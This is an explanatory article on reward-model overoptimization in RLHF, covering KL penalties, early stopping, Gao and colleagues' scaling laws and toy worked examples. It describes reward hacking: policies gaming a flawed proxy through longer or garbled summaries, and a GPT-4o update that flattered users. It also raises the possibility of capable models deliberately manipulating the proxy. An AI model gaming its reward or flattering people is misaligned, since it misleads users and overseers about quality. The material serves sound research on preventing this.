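# KL penalties and early stopping against reward-model overoptimization: the evidence and the proposed replacements

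## Reward models, KL divergence and what overoptimization means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, so past some point further training raises the score but makes the responses worse. This failure is called overoptimization. Developers usually limit it with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, or with early stopping, which ends training before the score reaches its maximum. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether the penalty has any benefit over early stopping, and some have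 proposed other penalties to replace it.

In this literature, the policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The reference policy is the model before this stage of training, usually already fine-tuned on example responses written by people.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the one that a person preferred. Developers collect comparisons because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. To turn the choices into a number that training can maximize, most RLHF systems assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and sets the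 probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. The zero point of a reward scale is therefore a convention, and experimenters often set it at the reference policy's average score.

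Developers build the reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, the score r, and training the model to assign high probability to the recorded choices. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the chosen response scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, so training raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

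Reward models are useful but imperfect. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on them. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But it was biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. A policy trained against such a model can get a higher reward by writing more.

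### Training against the score, and training too far

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The two algorithms that recur in the experiments are PPO and GRPO. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, clips each update so that training gains nothing by moving a probability far from its value under the most recent policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps the clipping but drops PPO's separate value-estimating model, and, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, judges each response against the scores of a group of responses to the same prompt. In both, the clipping limits a single step. Many small steps can still carry the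 policy a long way from the reference policy. (Direct preference methods such as DPO train the policy on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.)

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The gold reward is the measure an experiment treats as the truth, either human judgment or a stand-in for it. Early in training, both rise together. Overoptimization is the later stage, when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

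Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a 2026 course on RLHF that an overoptimized policy has become better at the proxy, even on unseen prompts, but the proxy has diverged from the real goal. Measuring the proxy reward on held-out prompts therefore does not reveal overoptimization.

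Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the training from light to very heavy. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by people. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the labelers' approval fell, diverging from the reward model's predictions, and for the most heavily trained policies the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

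### KL divergence and the penalized objective

To say how hard a policy has trained, researchers need a measure of how much it has changed, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. For one prompt it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where π is the trained policy and π_ref the reference policy. Experimenters then average over prompts.

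Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. After training, the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. The log ratio is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for A and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for B. The KL divergence is the average of these log ratios, weighted by the trained policy's probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the policy had not changed, the divergence would be zero.

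KL divergence depends on the direction of measurement, although many authors call it "KL distance". In the same example, averaging over the reference policy's responses and inverting the ratio gives 0.51 nats. RLHF instead averages over the trained policy's own responses. This version is easy to estimate during training by sampling a response, computing its log probability under both models, and subtracting. The log ratios of the individual tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) add up over a response, so real values can far exceed those of the toy example. One of Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily trained policies reached a KL of 250.

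The penalized objective subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the expected proxy reward. Training then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E[r(x, y)] is the average proxy reward of the policy's responses and β, the penalty weight, sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. In practice the algorithm lowers the reward of each sampled response by β times its log ratio.

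If training could find the exact maximum, the probability of each response would be proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(x, y)/β), as Liu and colleagues derive. Suppose A in the example above scores one point more than B. The best policy then gives A a probability of 73% with β = 1, 90% with β = 0.46 (the policy whose KL was 0.37 nats), and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. A smaller β increases both the proxy reward and the divergence. The formula favors whatever the reward model scores higher, whether or not people would agree.

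Stiennon and colleagues included the KL term partly to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response. Their other reason, which bears on overoptimization, was to keep the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy.

In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert reports that the first work on RLHF for language models adjusted β automatically to hold KL near a target, and that developers later settled on a small fixed β. Many recipes for training reasoning models and tool-using agents now leave the penalty out, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Developers often train reasoning models on rewards from a program that checks the answer, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization than a learned reward model. How well the penalty works is therefore mainly a question about learned rewards.

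### The gold–KL frontier

Researchers usually show overoptimization by saving the policy at many points in training and plotting each copy's gold reward against its KL divergence. As KL divergence increases, gold reward rises to a peak and then falls. The gold–KL frontier is the highest gold reward that a method reaches at each KL divergence.

A KL penalty can help by stopping training at a better point on an unchanged curve of gold reward against KL divergence, or by raising the curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gold reward without a penalty rises from 0 to 1.0 at 20 nats, slips to 0.95 at 30 nats, and drops to 0.4 by 100 nats, where training ends. With a penalty, training settles at 30 nats. If the gold reward there is 0.95, the curve is unchanged. The penalty has prevented the drop to 0.4, but stopping the unpenalized run at 30 nats would have produced an equally good policy.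 If the penalized policy instead scores 1.3 at 30 nats, it is better than any policy the unpenalized run produced, and the penalty has raised the curve.

Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the two runs at equal KL or comparing their peaks. Comparing only the final policies is not enough, because the penalized run finishes well ahead in both cases.

There is reason to expect that a KL penalty only stops optimization earlier. For a suitable β, maximizing the penalized objective is equivalent to maximizing proxy reward under a fixed limit on KL. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that a tighter limit leaves the policy optimizing the same flawed proxy in a smaller region. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a related argument, that the penalty controls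 how far the policy moves but not in which directions, so it restrains good and bad changes alike.

Neither argument settles the matter, because two policies at the same KL can be very different. An exact solution of the penalized problem has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL, and an unpenalized run passing through the same KL may have less. The extra proxy reward may or may not bring extra gold reward, depending on the reward model, and only an experiment can show which. In the first careful measurement, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that it brought none and called the penalty's effect akin to early stopping. A paper claims the larger benefit when it reports a better trade-off between KL and gold reward, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does for a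 method that periodically resets the reference policy.

The frontier is an imperfect way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a very small, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially. Optimization methods also increase KL at very different rates, so comparing runs at equal KL is most informative when they differ only in how they limit overoptimization.

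### Gold reward models in place of people

Plotting such curves with human judges would be expensive, because a study of overoptimization needs enough new judgments to detect small differences at each of many points in many runs. Stiennon and colleagues' training data alone took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense with a synthetic design that most later studies have copied. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. This gold model replaced human judges and could score any number of responses at almost no cost. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then trained policies against a proxy and scored the results with both the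 proxy and the gold model.

Later experiments use the same setup with different models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 70 million and 160 million, and justifies using the larger model in place of people by the difference in size. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the judgments of gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose language model, as its gold measure.

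A policy can exploit the difference between the proxy and the labels, and also the difference between the labels and what people really want. The experiment can measure only the first, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. Stiennon and colleagues recount that in an earlier OpenAI project, labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. After much closer training and supervision, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). A larger failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that endorsed nearly anything users told it. Lambert's *Lecture 9* traces the fault to a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later, although users in its trials had preferred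 it. A gold model built from the same ratings would probably have given the update a high score too.

Using gold and proxy models from the same family can hide errors in a similar way. If the models share a bias, a policy that exploits it gains reward from both, and the graph shows no fall in the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses Qwen3 models for both the gold model and the proxies. It acknowledges that shared biases may account for part of the advantage it measures, and that even agreement between judges would not establish quality as judged by people.

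Model labels are also less noisy than human ones, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) acknowledges about its own synthetic experiments. This difference can determine whether overoptimization appears. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, compared policies trained on human labels, on plain GPT-4 labels, and on labels from a varied panel of simulated annotators with random errors added. The policies trained on human labels and on the noisy panel's labels improved and then got worse, while those trained on plain GPT-4 labels did not get worse. Noise is not always necessary for overoptimization, since Gao and colleagues' policies overoptimized even though their gold model labeled every pair without noise. But the height of the peak and the KL at which it occurs depend on the particular models and labels used,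 so a developer cannot apply them to a system trained on real people's choices. Comparing two methods of limiting overoptimization against the same gold model is more reliable, provided that neither method benefits more than the other from the biases that the gold and proxy models share.

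## The experiments that first measured KL penalties against gold reward

The early evidence on KL penalties and gold reward comes from two experiments at OpenAI. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues varied the penalty weight and had people judge the resulting policies. In 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold reward model, which let them follow whole training runs and compare penalized runs with unpenalized ones.

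### Varying the penalty weight with human judges

The summarization policies described above, which improved under light training and got worse under heavy training, differed in their KL penalty weight, β. Stiennon and colleagues list three 1.3-billion-parameter policies that they trained against the same version of the reward model. The KL divergence reached 3.8 nats with β = 0.10, 9.4 with β = 0.07, and 19.0 with β = 0.05, so halving the weight multiplied the divergence by five.

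The summaries from the policy that reached 250 nats show how bad heavy overoptimization can get. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a password left saved on a work computer used the same odd words and misspellings, and several ended with "pls halp". The researchers noted that the summaries still gave the rough gist. The reward model had learned to recognize relevant content, but it also gave high scores to a style that no person would want.

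The experiment showed that a KL penalty can be too weak. It did not test whether a penalty does anything early stopping cannot, because the researchers did not compare the penalized policies with less penalized ones stopped at the same KL.

Other OpenAI projects of the time set the weight by trial and error. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), the researchers chose β ad hoc to reach a KL range they considered reasonable, using 0.02 for most runs after trying 0.01 and 0.03. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings of the trained policies were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

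The InstructGPT result is good evidence that a well-chosen penalty beats no penalty when training runs for a fixed time. But it gives only one rating for each penalty weight, and the run with β = 0 may have passed through an equally good policy before it reached the poor one that people rated. Testing this required measuring quality at many points in many runs.

### The design of the 2022 experiment

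Gao and colleagues worked in the InstructGPT setting, where the prompts are instructions for a broad range of language tasks and all the models belong to the GPT-3 family. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model was InstructGPT's reward model. Most experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, fine-tuned on human-written example responses and then trained with PPO. They set the KL penalty weight to zero except in runs that tested the penalty.

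The researchers trained the proxies on pairs of responses, labeling the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They also tried drawing the labels at random, with probabilities based on the gold scores, but the results were noisier. After training, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means a policy's average response is one standard deviation better than the reference policy's.

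The experiments also covered best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The reference policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only 5.9 nats.

A riddle from the best-of-n experiments shows how the proxy and gold scores can diverge. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had 12 million parameters. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 and −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.95 and 0.55, so it scored higher than the sponge even on the gold model. Single questions are noisy, and the paper's clean curves average over many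 of them, but the example shows that the gold score counts as the truth only because the experiment defines it that way.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* had described KL divergence as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. Gao and colleagues found that this works within one method but not between methods, because PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although PPO reaches a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at the same average proxy reward, human judges rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally, although the PPO policies were further from the reference policy. A fair test of the KL penalty must therefore compare PPO runs with each other.

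### A formula for gold reward

For PPO without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes how gold reward changes during training:

gold reward = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref).

The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to each curve. (The paper writes them as α and β, but this β is unrelated to the penalty weight.) A larger a makes gold reward rise faster, and a larger b makes the gains run out sooner. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. This makes d convenient to use, because a graph against d looks much like a graph against training time.

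The peak follows from setting the slope of the curve to zero. Differentiating the formula with respect to d gives

slope = a − b log d − b.

This equals zero when log d = a/b − 1, so gold reward peaks at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

At that point a − b log d equals b, so the gold reward at the peak is simply b times d.

Take the invented values a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. The ratio a/b is 2.5, so the peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, which is a KL divergence of 20 nats. The gold reward there is 0.2 × 4.48 = 0.90. The whole curve looks like this:

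| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0.00 |

If the formula holds, stopping at half the KL of the peak gives 95% of the maximum gold reward, and stopping at twice that KL gives 92%, whatever the values of a and b. Training much further can erase the whole gain, because the gold reward falls back to its starting level at e², or about 7.4, times the KL of the peak.

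The formula is an empirical fit, not derived from a theory. It must be wrong very close to the reference policy, because its slope becomes infinite there. Gao and colleagues found that replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes this problem but predicts gold reward substantially worse at high KL. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d, and the best fits used very small powers, which behave almost like a logarithm.

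"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" has stronger evidence for its best-of-n formula than for its PPO formula. The best-of-n formula is d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The paper chose this formula using samples of up to n = 1,000, then tested whether it predicted results for larger n, up to 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL. For PPO, the paper fitted the formula to the low-KL part of curves the researchers had already seen and checked how well the fit extended to the rest.

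Later work provides stronger evidence for the rise and fall of gold reward than for the exact formula. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the general pattern with openly available models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also describes methods that train directly on preferences, but that a quadratic in d fits about as well.

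### How the coefficients change

To study the effect of reward model size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. The same value of *a* fitted the PPO curves for all the proxies, but *b* fell smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter count.

The position of the peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a small fall in b has a large effect. In the example above, lowering b from 0.20 to 0.18 while keeping a at 0.5 moves the peak from 20 to 35 nats and raises its gold reward from 0.90 to 1.07. A larger reward model therefore lets a developer train further and get a better policy. For the same reason, no single KL limit is right for all reward models.

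The researchers connect a and b to two ways a proxy can fail. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus unrelated noise. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, responses that score two points above average on the proxy gain only one point of gold reward on average, because the other point is noise. The researchers associate this shortfall with a. More selection still never lowers gold reward in this case.

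In extremal Goodhart, the proxy relies on a pattern that holds in its training data but not elsewhere. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think this failure causes most of the fall in gold reward, and they associate it with b. If they are right, the decrease in b would mean that larger reward models stay accurate further from their training data.

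This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. Lead author Leo Gao announced the paper in a forum post under the username leogao, and one reader doubted in the comments that the effects separate so neatly. The reply was that some regressional effects do separate cleanly, but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

Training a 12-million-parameter proxy on more comparisons also gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, although a and b changed less regularly than they did with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

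Policy size made less difference than the researchers expected. A larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's faults sooner because it is a more capable optimizer. They trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are small by current standards.

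Gao and colleagues did not expect their policies to manipulate the proxy deliberately, because the models were not powerful enough. They warn that the scaling laws may no longer hold if later, more capable models do so.

### The penalty sweep

To test the KL penalty, the researchers fixed the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each and trained with PPO at several penalty weights, including zero. They recorded proxy reward, gold reward and KL divergence throughout each run.

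The penalty limited how far the policy moved. KL rose almost continuously during training, but it leveled off in the runs with higher penalty weights. Gold reward leveled off too, at the value corresponding to that KL. The paper reports that the penalty made gold reward "converge earlier," meaning that the run stopped advancing partway along the curve of gold reward against KL, where an unpenalized run would have continued.

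Penalized and unpenalized runs had the same gold reward at any given KL, so the KL penalty did not shift the gold–KL frontier. Gao and colleagues concluded that the penalty's effect on gold reward was "akin to early stopping".

At a given KL, however, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unpenalized policy at 30 nats has a proxy reward of 1.6 and a gold reward of 0.9. A penalized policy at 30 nats might have a proxy reward of 2.0 and the same gold reward. The gap between the two rewards has grown from 0.7 to 1.1, and the additional 0.4 points of proxy reward have not improved quality.

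The penalty therefore worked as designed, since the penalized objective is to gain as much proxy reward as possible for each nat of KL. A developer who could see only proxy reward and KL would have concluded that the penalty produced better policies, but the gold reward scores did not support that conclusion.

Stiennon and colleagues had included the penalty partly to keep the policy's responses close to those the reward model saw in training. If the penalty did this better than stopping unpenalized training at the same KL, the penalized policies should have had a higher gold reward at that KL, but they did not in this experiment.

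Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, the researchers set β to zero in all their other PPO runs. The scaling law and its coefficients therefore describe training without an explicit KL penalty. They apply to penalized training only as far as the sweep's result holds.

### How far the result can be trusted

Gao and colleagues caution that the equivalence "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings such as learning rate and batch size that researchers choose before training. They had mostly used default settings for PPO. When a reader of leogao's forum post asked for details, the reply was that there was some evidence that the equivalence did not hold with other hyperparameters, but that the researchers had also seen it in other environments. The reply did not name the hyperparameters or the environments.

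Another reader asked whether the authors had quantified the equivalence. They replied that they had not and were "just observing" that the gold reward curves overlapped on the graph. This implied that early stopping alone could reach any point on the frontier, but they were less confident in this result than in the paper's others. Comparing the curves by eye can rule out a large benefit from the penalty but could miss a small one. The sweep also covered only one combination of policy and proxy sizes.

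Even the unpenalized runs were restrained, because PPO limits each update, which acts as an implicit penalty on divergence from a recent version of the policy. Gao and colleagues point out that this also makes divergence from the reference policy grow much more slowly. The sweep therefore compared PPO's built-in restraint with the same restraint plus an explicit penalty. It does not show what the penalty would do in an algorithm without such a restraint. Gao and colleagues did not know why PPO's indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

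All the experiments in the paper used the InstructGPT environment. A footnote reports "visually similar results" in WebGPT, where a model answers questions using a web browser. The footnote concerns the paper's results in general, so the forum reply is more direct evidence that the finding about the penalty recurred elsewhere.

In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that their synthetic method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The proxy in the penalty sweep was a fifth the size of the gold model, much closer than the smallest proxies in the study. Errors shared by the two models would distort the comparison between penalized and unpenalized runs only if one kind of training exploited them more than the other. This is a real possibility because the penalized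 runs reached higher proxy reward, but the experiment provides no way to check it.

A reader in leogao's thread pointed out that penalized training and early stopping must have produced different policies, even though the gold model scored them equally, because their proxy rewards differed. When asked how far apart two such policies were in KL, Gao and colleagues replied that they did not have the data. They had not measured entropy either, which reflects how varied a policy's responses are, but said that it typically falls steadily during training. The penalty may have preserved more variety than early stopping did, which was the other reason Stiennon and colleagues gave for using it, but the sweep could not have detected this because it measured only average reward.

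The same reader argued that the equivalence must fail if the proxy is good enough. A proxy trained with enough parameters and data would give almost the same scores as the gold model, so if the penalty still produced more proxy reward at each KL, it would also have to produce more gold reward. The authors replied that a penalized policy needs many more training steps to reach a given KL. They guessed that the penalty had not raised gold reward in their runs because the policy may find additional ways to exploit the proxy during those extra steps. If so, the extra proxy reward comes entirely from the proxy's errors and would disappear as reward models improved.

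## Why a KL penalty can act like early stopping

In an idealized model of training, a policy trained without a KL penalty passes through the optimal policy for each penalty weight. Choosing a penalty weight is then equivalent to choosing when to stop. Real training differs from this model, and the differences determine whether a penalty can do anything that early stopping cannot.

### The best policy under a penalty

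For one prompt, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective, E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), has the exponential form given earlier:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Substituting this expression for the reward turns the penalized objective of any policy π into

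β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical. π* therefore maximizes the objective. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this proof, which needs no calculus.

### Unpenalized training passes through the same policies

Suppose training can adjust the probability of each response freely and follows the natural gradient. The natural gradient is the direction that increases the average reward fastest for a given small change in the policy, measured by KL divergence. Each step then multiplies the probability of every response by exp(step size × reward) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, as *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) explains. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that this is the multiplicative weights rule,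 a classic method for shifting weight toward better options.

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If t is the sum of all the step sizes so far, the policy is

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(t × r(y)),

where ∝ means "proportional to". This is the penalized optimum with t in place of 1/β. Stopping unpenalized training at time t therefore gives the same policy as training to the end with β = 1/t. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved a more general version that covers sequences of decisions.

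With a penalty, the policy follows the same path more slowly. Let s be the number that multiplies the proxy reward in the exponent, which starts at zero. Without a penalty, s grows at a constant rate of 1. A penalty reduces this rate to 1 − βs, because its pull toward the reference policy gets stronger as the policy moves away. (The update rule in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) has the same form.) The solution is

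s = (1 − exp(−βt))/β.

Early in training, s is close to t, so the penalty makes almost no difference. With β = 0.1, for example, s reaches 0.95 at time 1, compared with 1 in an unpenalized run. Only later does s level off at 1/β, so a short run with a small β is a weak test of the penalty.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The ordinary response has a reference probability of 0.90, a proxy reward of 0 and a gold reward of 0. The good response has a reference probability of 0.09, a proxy reward of 1 and a gold reward of 1. The exploiting response has a reference probability of 0.01, a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of −1.

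| s | Ordinary | Good | Exploiting | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1.46 | −0.33 | 2.49 |

The policy improves at first because the good response gains more probability than the exploiting one. But each unit of s multiplies the exploiting response's weight by 7.4 and the good response's weight by 2.7, so the exploiting response eventually dominates. Gold reward peaks at about 0.14, when s is about 1.2, and then falls while proxy reward keeps rising.

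An unpenalized run reaches the policy in the second row at time 1, and a run with β = 1 settles there. With β = 0.5, the run passes the peak and settles at s = 2, where the policy is slightly worse than the reference policy. This penalty prevents the larger loss at s = 3 but not overoptimization.

A developer who knew the gold reward could reach its peak either by stopping at time 1.2 or by setting β to about 0.83. With the penalty, training can continue without overshooting the peak, but choosing β is as hard as choosing when to stop. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives formulas for KL and true reward at each penalty weight for any finite set of responses.

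### The most proxy reward for its KL, but not the most gold reward

The penalized optimum, π*, has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence. A policy with the same KL and more proxy reward would incur the same penalty, so it would score higher than π* on the penalized objective, which π* maximizes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) includes a formal proof that penalizing KL and limiting it are equivalent.

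This argument does not depend on gold reward. If the exploiting response deserved its score of 2, the policies, proxy rewards and KL divergences in the table would be the same, but gold reward would equal proxy reward and rise throughout training.

A policy with the same KL as the penalized optimum can have a much higher gold reward. At 0.92 nats, the penalized optimum has a gold reward of 0.06. A policy that gives the good response a probability of 0.64, the ordinary response 0.36, and the exploiting response almost nothing has the same KL, but its gold reward is 0.64. Its proxy reward is also 0.64, compared with 0.83 for the penalized optimum, so the penalized objective is higher for the policy with the lower gold reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies a more extreme mismatch, in which the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed (very large errors are not especially rare).

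### The penalty's origin and the Bayesian reading

The KL penalty is older than RLHF for language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) traces it to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who called it "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017 and "KL-control" in 2019. That same year, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined it with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and this combination became standard.

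Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and justify the penalty as a way to prevent it. They argue that collapse would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model should be able to produce varied text.

Training with a KL penalty can be interpreted as Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating beliefs from evidence. The reference policy is the prior, or the belief before seeing the evidence. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior, or updated belief. The smaller β is, the more strongly the reward model's scores count as evidence. The same mathematics applies outside language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to agents that take many steps and describes it as a known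 result from research that treats control problems as inference.

In this reading, overoptimization comes from giving too much weight to unreliable evidence. The reading takes the reward model as given, so it can't be used to determine how much weight its scores deserve. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

Gao and colleagues applied this reading to their own unpenalized runs, relying on the equivalence with early stopping. They suggested that it might explain why larger policies did not overoptimize sooner: a larger model may be a more accurate prior without exploiting the proxy any more than a smaller one does. They did not test this hypothesis.

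### Where real training departs from the ideal

Some measurements fit the idealized model. If the reference policy's proxy rewards are normally distributed with variance v, the model predicts that average proxy reward rises by sv and that KL equals s²v/2. Without a penalty, KL should therefore grow with the square of training time, and proxy reward should rise in proportion to the square root of KL. Gao and colleagues observed roughly this growth in KL and, at higher KL, roughly the square-root relationship. Korbak and colleagues had listed the square-root relationship among the regularities that the Bayesian reading did not yet explain.

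But the 2022 PPO runs cannot have followed the idealized path closely. Every policy on that path has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL, so no other method could get more proxy reward at the same KL. Yet best-of-n sampling reached proxy rewards similar to those of unpenalized PPO at far lower KL. The penalized PPO runs also had more proxy reward at each KL than the unpenalized run, whereas the idealized model predicts no difference. The idealized model therefore shows how a penalty can act like early stopping, but it does not fully explain why the gold reward curves in that experiment overlapped.

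The mismatch arises partly because all of a language model's responses depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one response more probable also changes the probabilities of many others. If the model learns to write longer answers to one prompt, it may write longer answers to the rest. There may be no setting of the parameters that produces π* exactly.

Practical algorithms also do not follow the natural gradient exactly. Cen and colleagues found that the natural gradient took a more direct path to the optimum than the ordinary gradient on a problem with three options and a penalty that favors varied choices. If each response has its own adjustable score, the ordinary gradient changes that score in proportion to the response's current probability, so rare responses gain probability slowly at first.

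This can make early stopping better than a penalty. In the three-response example, an unpenalized run that follows the ordinary gradient has a gold reward of about 0.24 when its KL reaches 0.12 nats, compared with 0.14 for the penalized optimum at the same KL. Its proxy reward is slightly lower (0.29 compared with 0.32). The unpenalized run has the higher gold reward because the exploiting response starts out rare and has gained little probability by then. A penalized run that continues to convergence ends at π* with either gradient, so it loses this advantage. The result depends on the invented numbers, but it shows that the two methods can differ once training leaves the idealized path.

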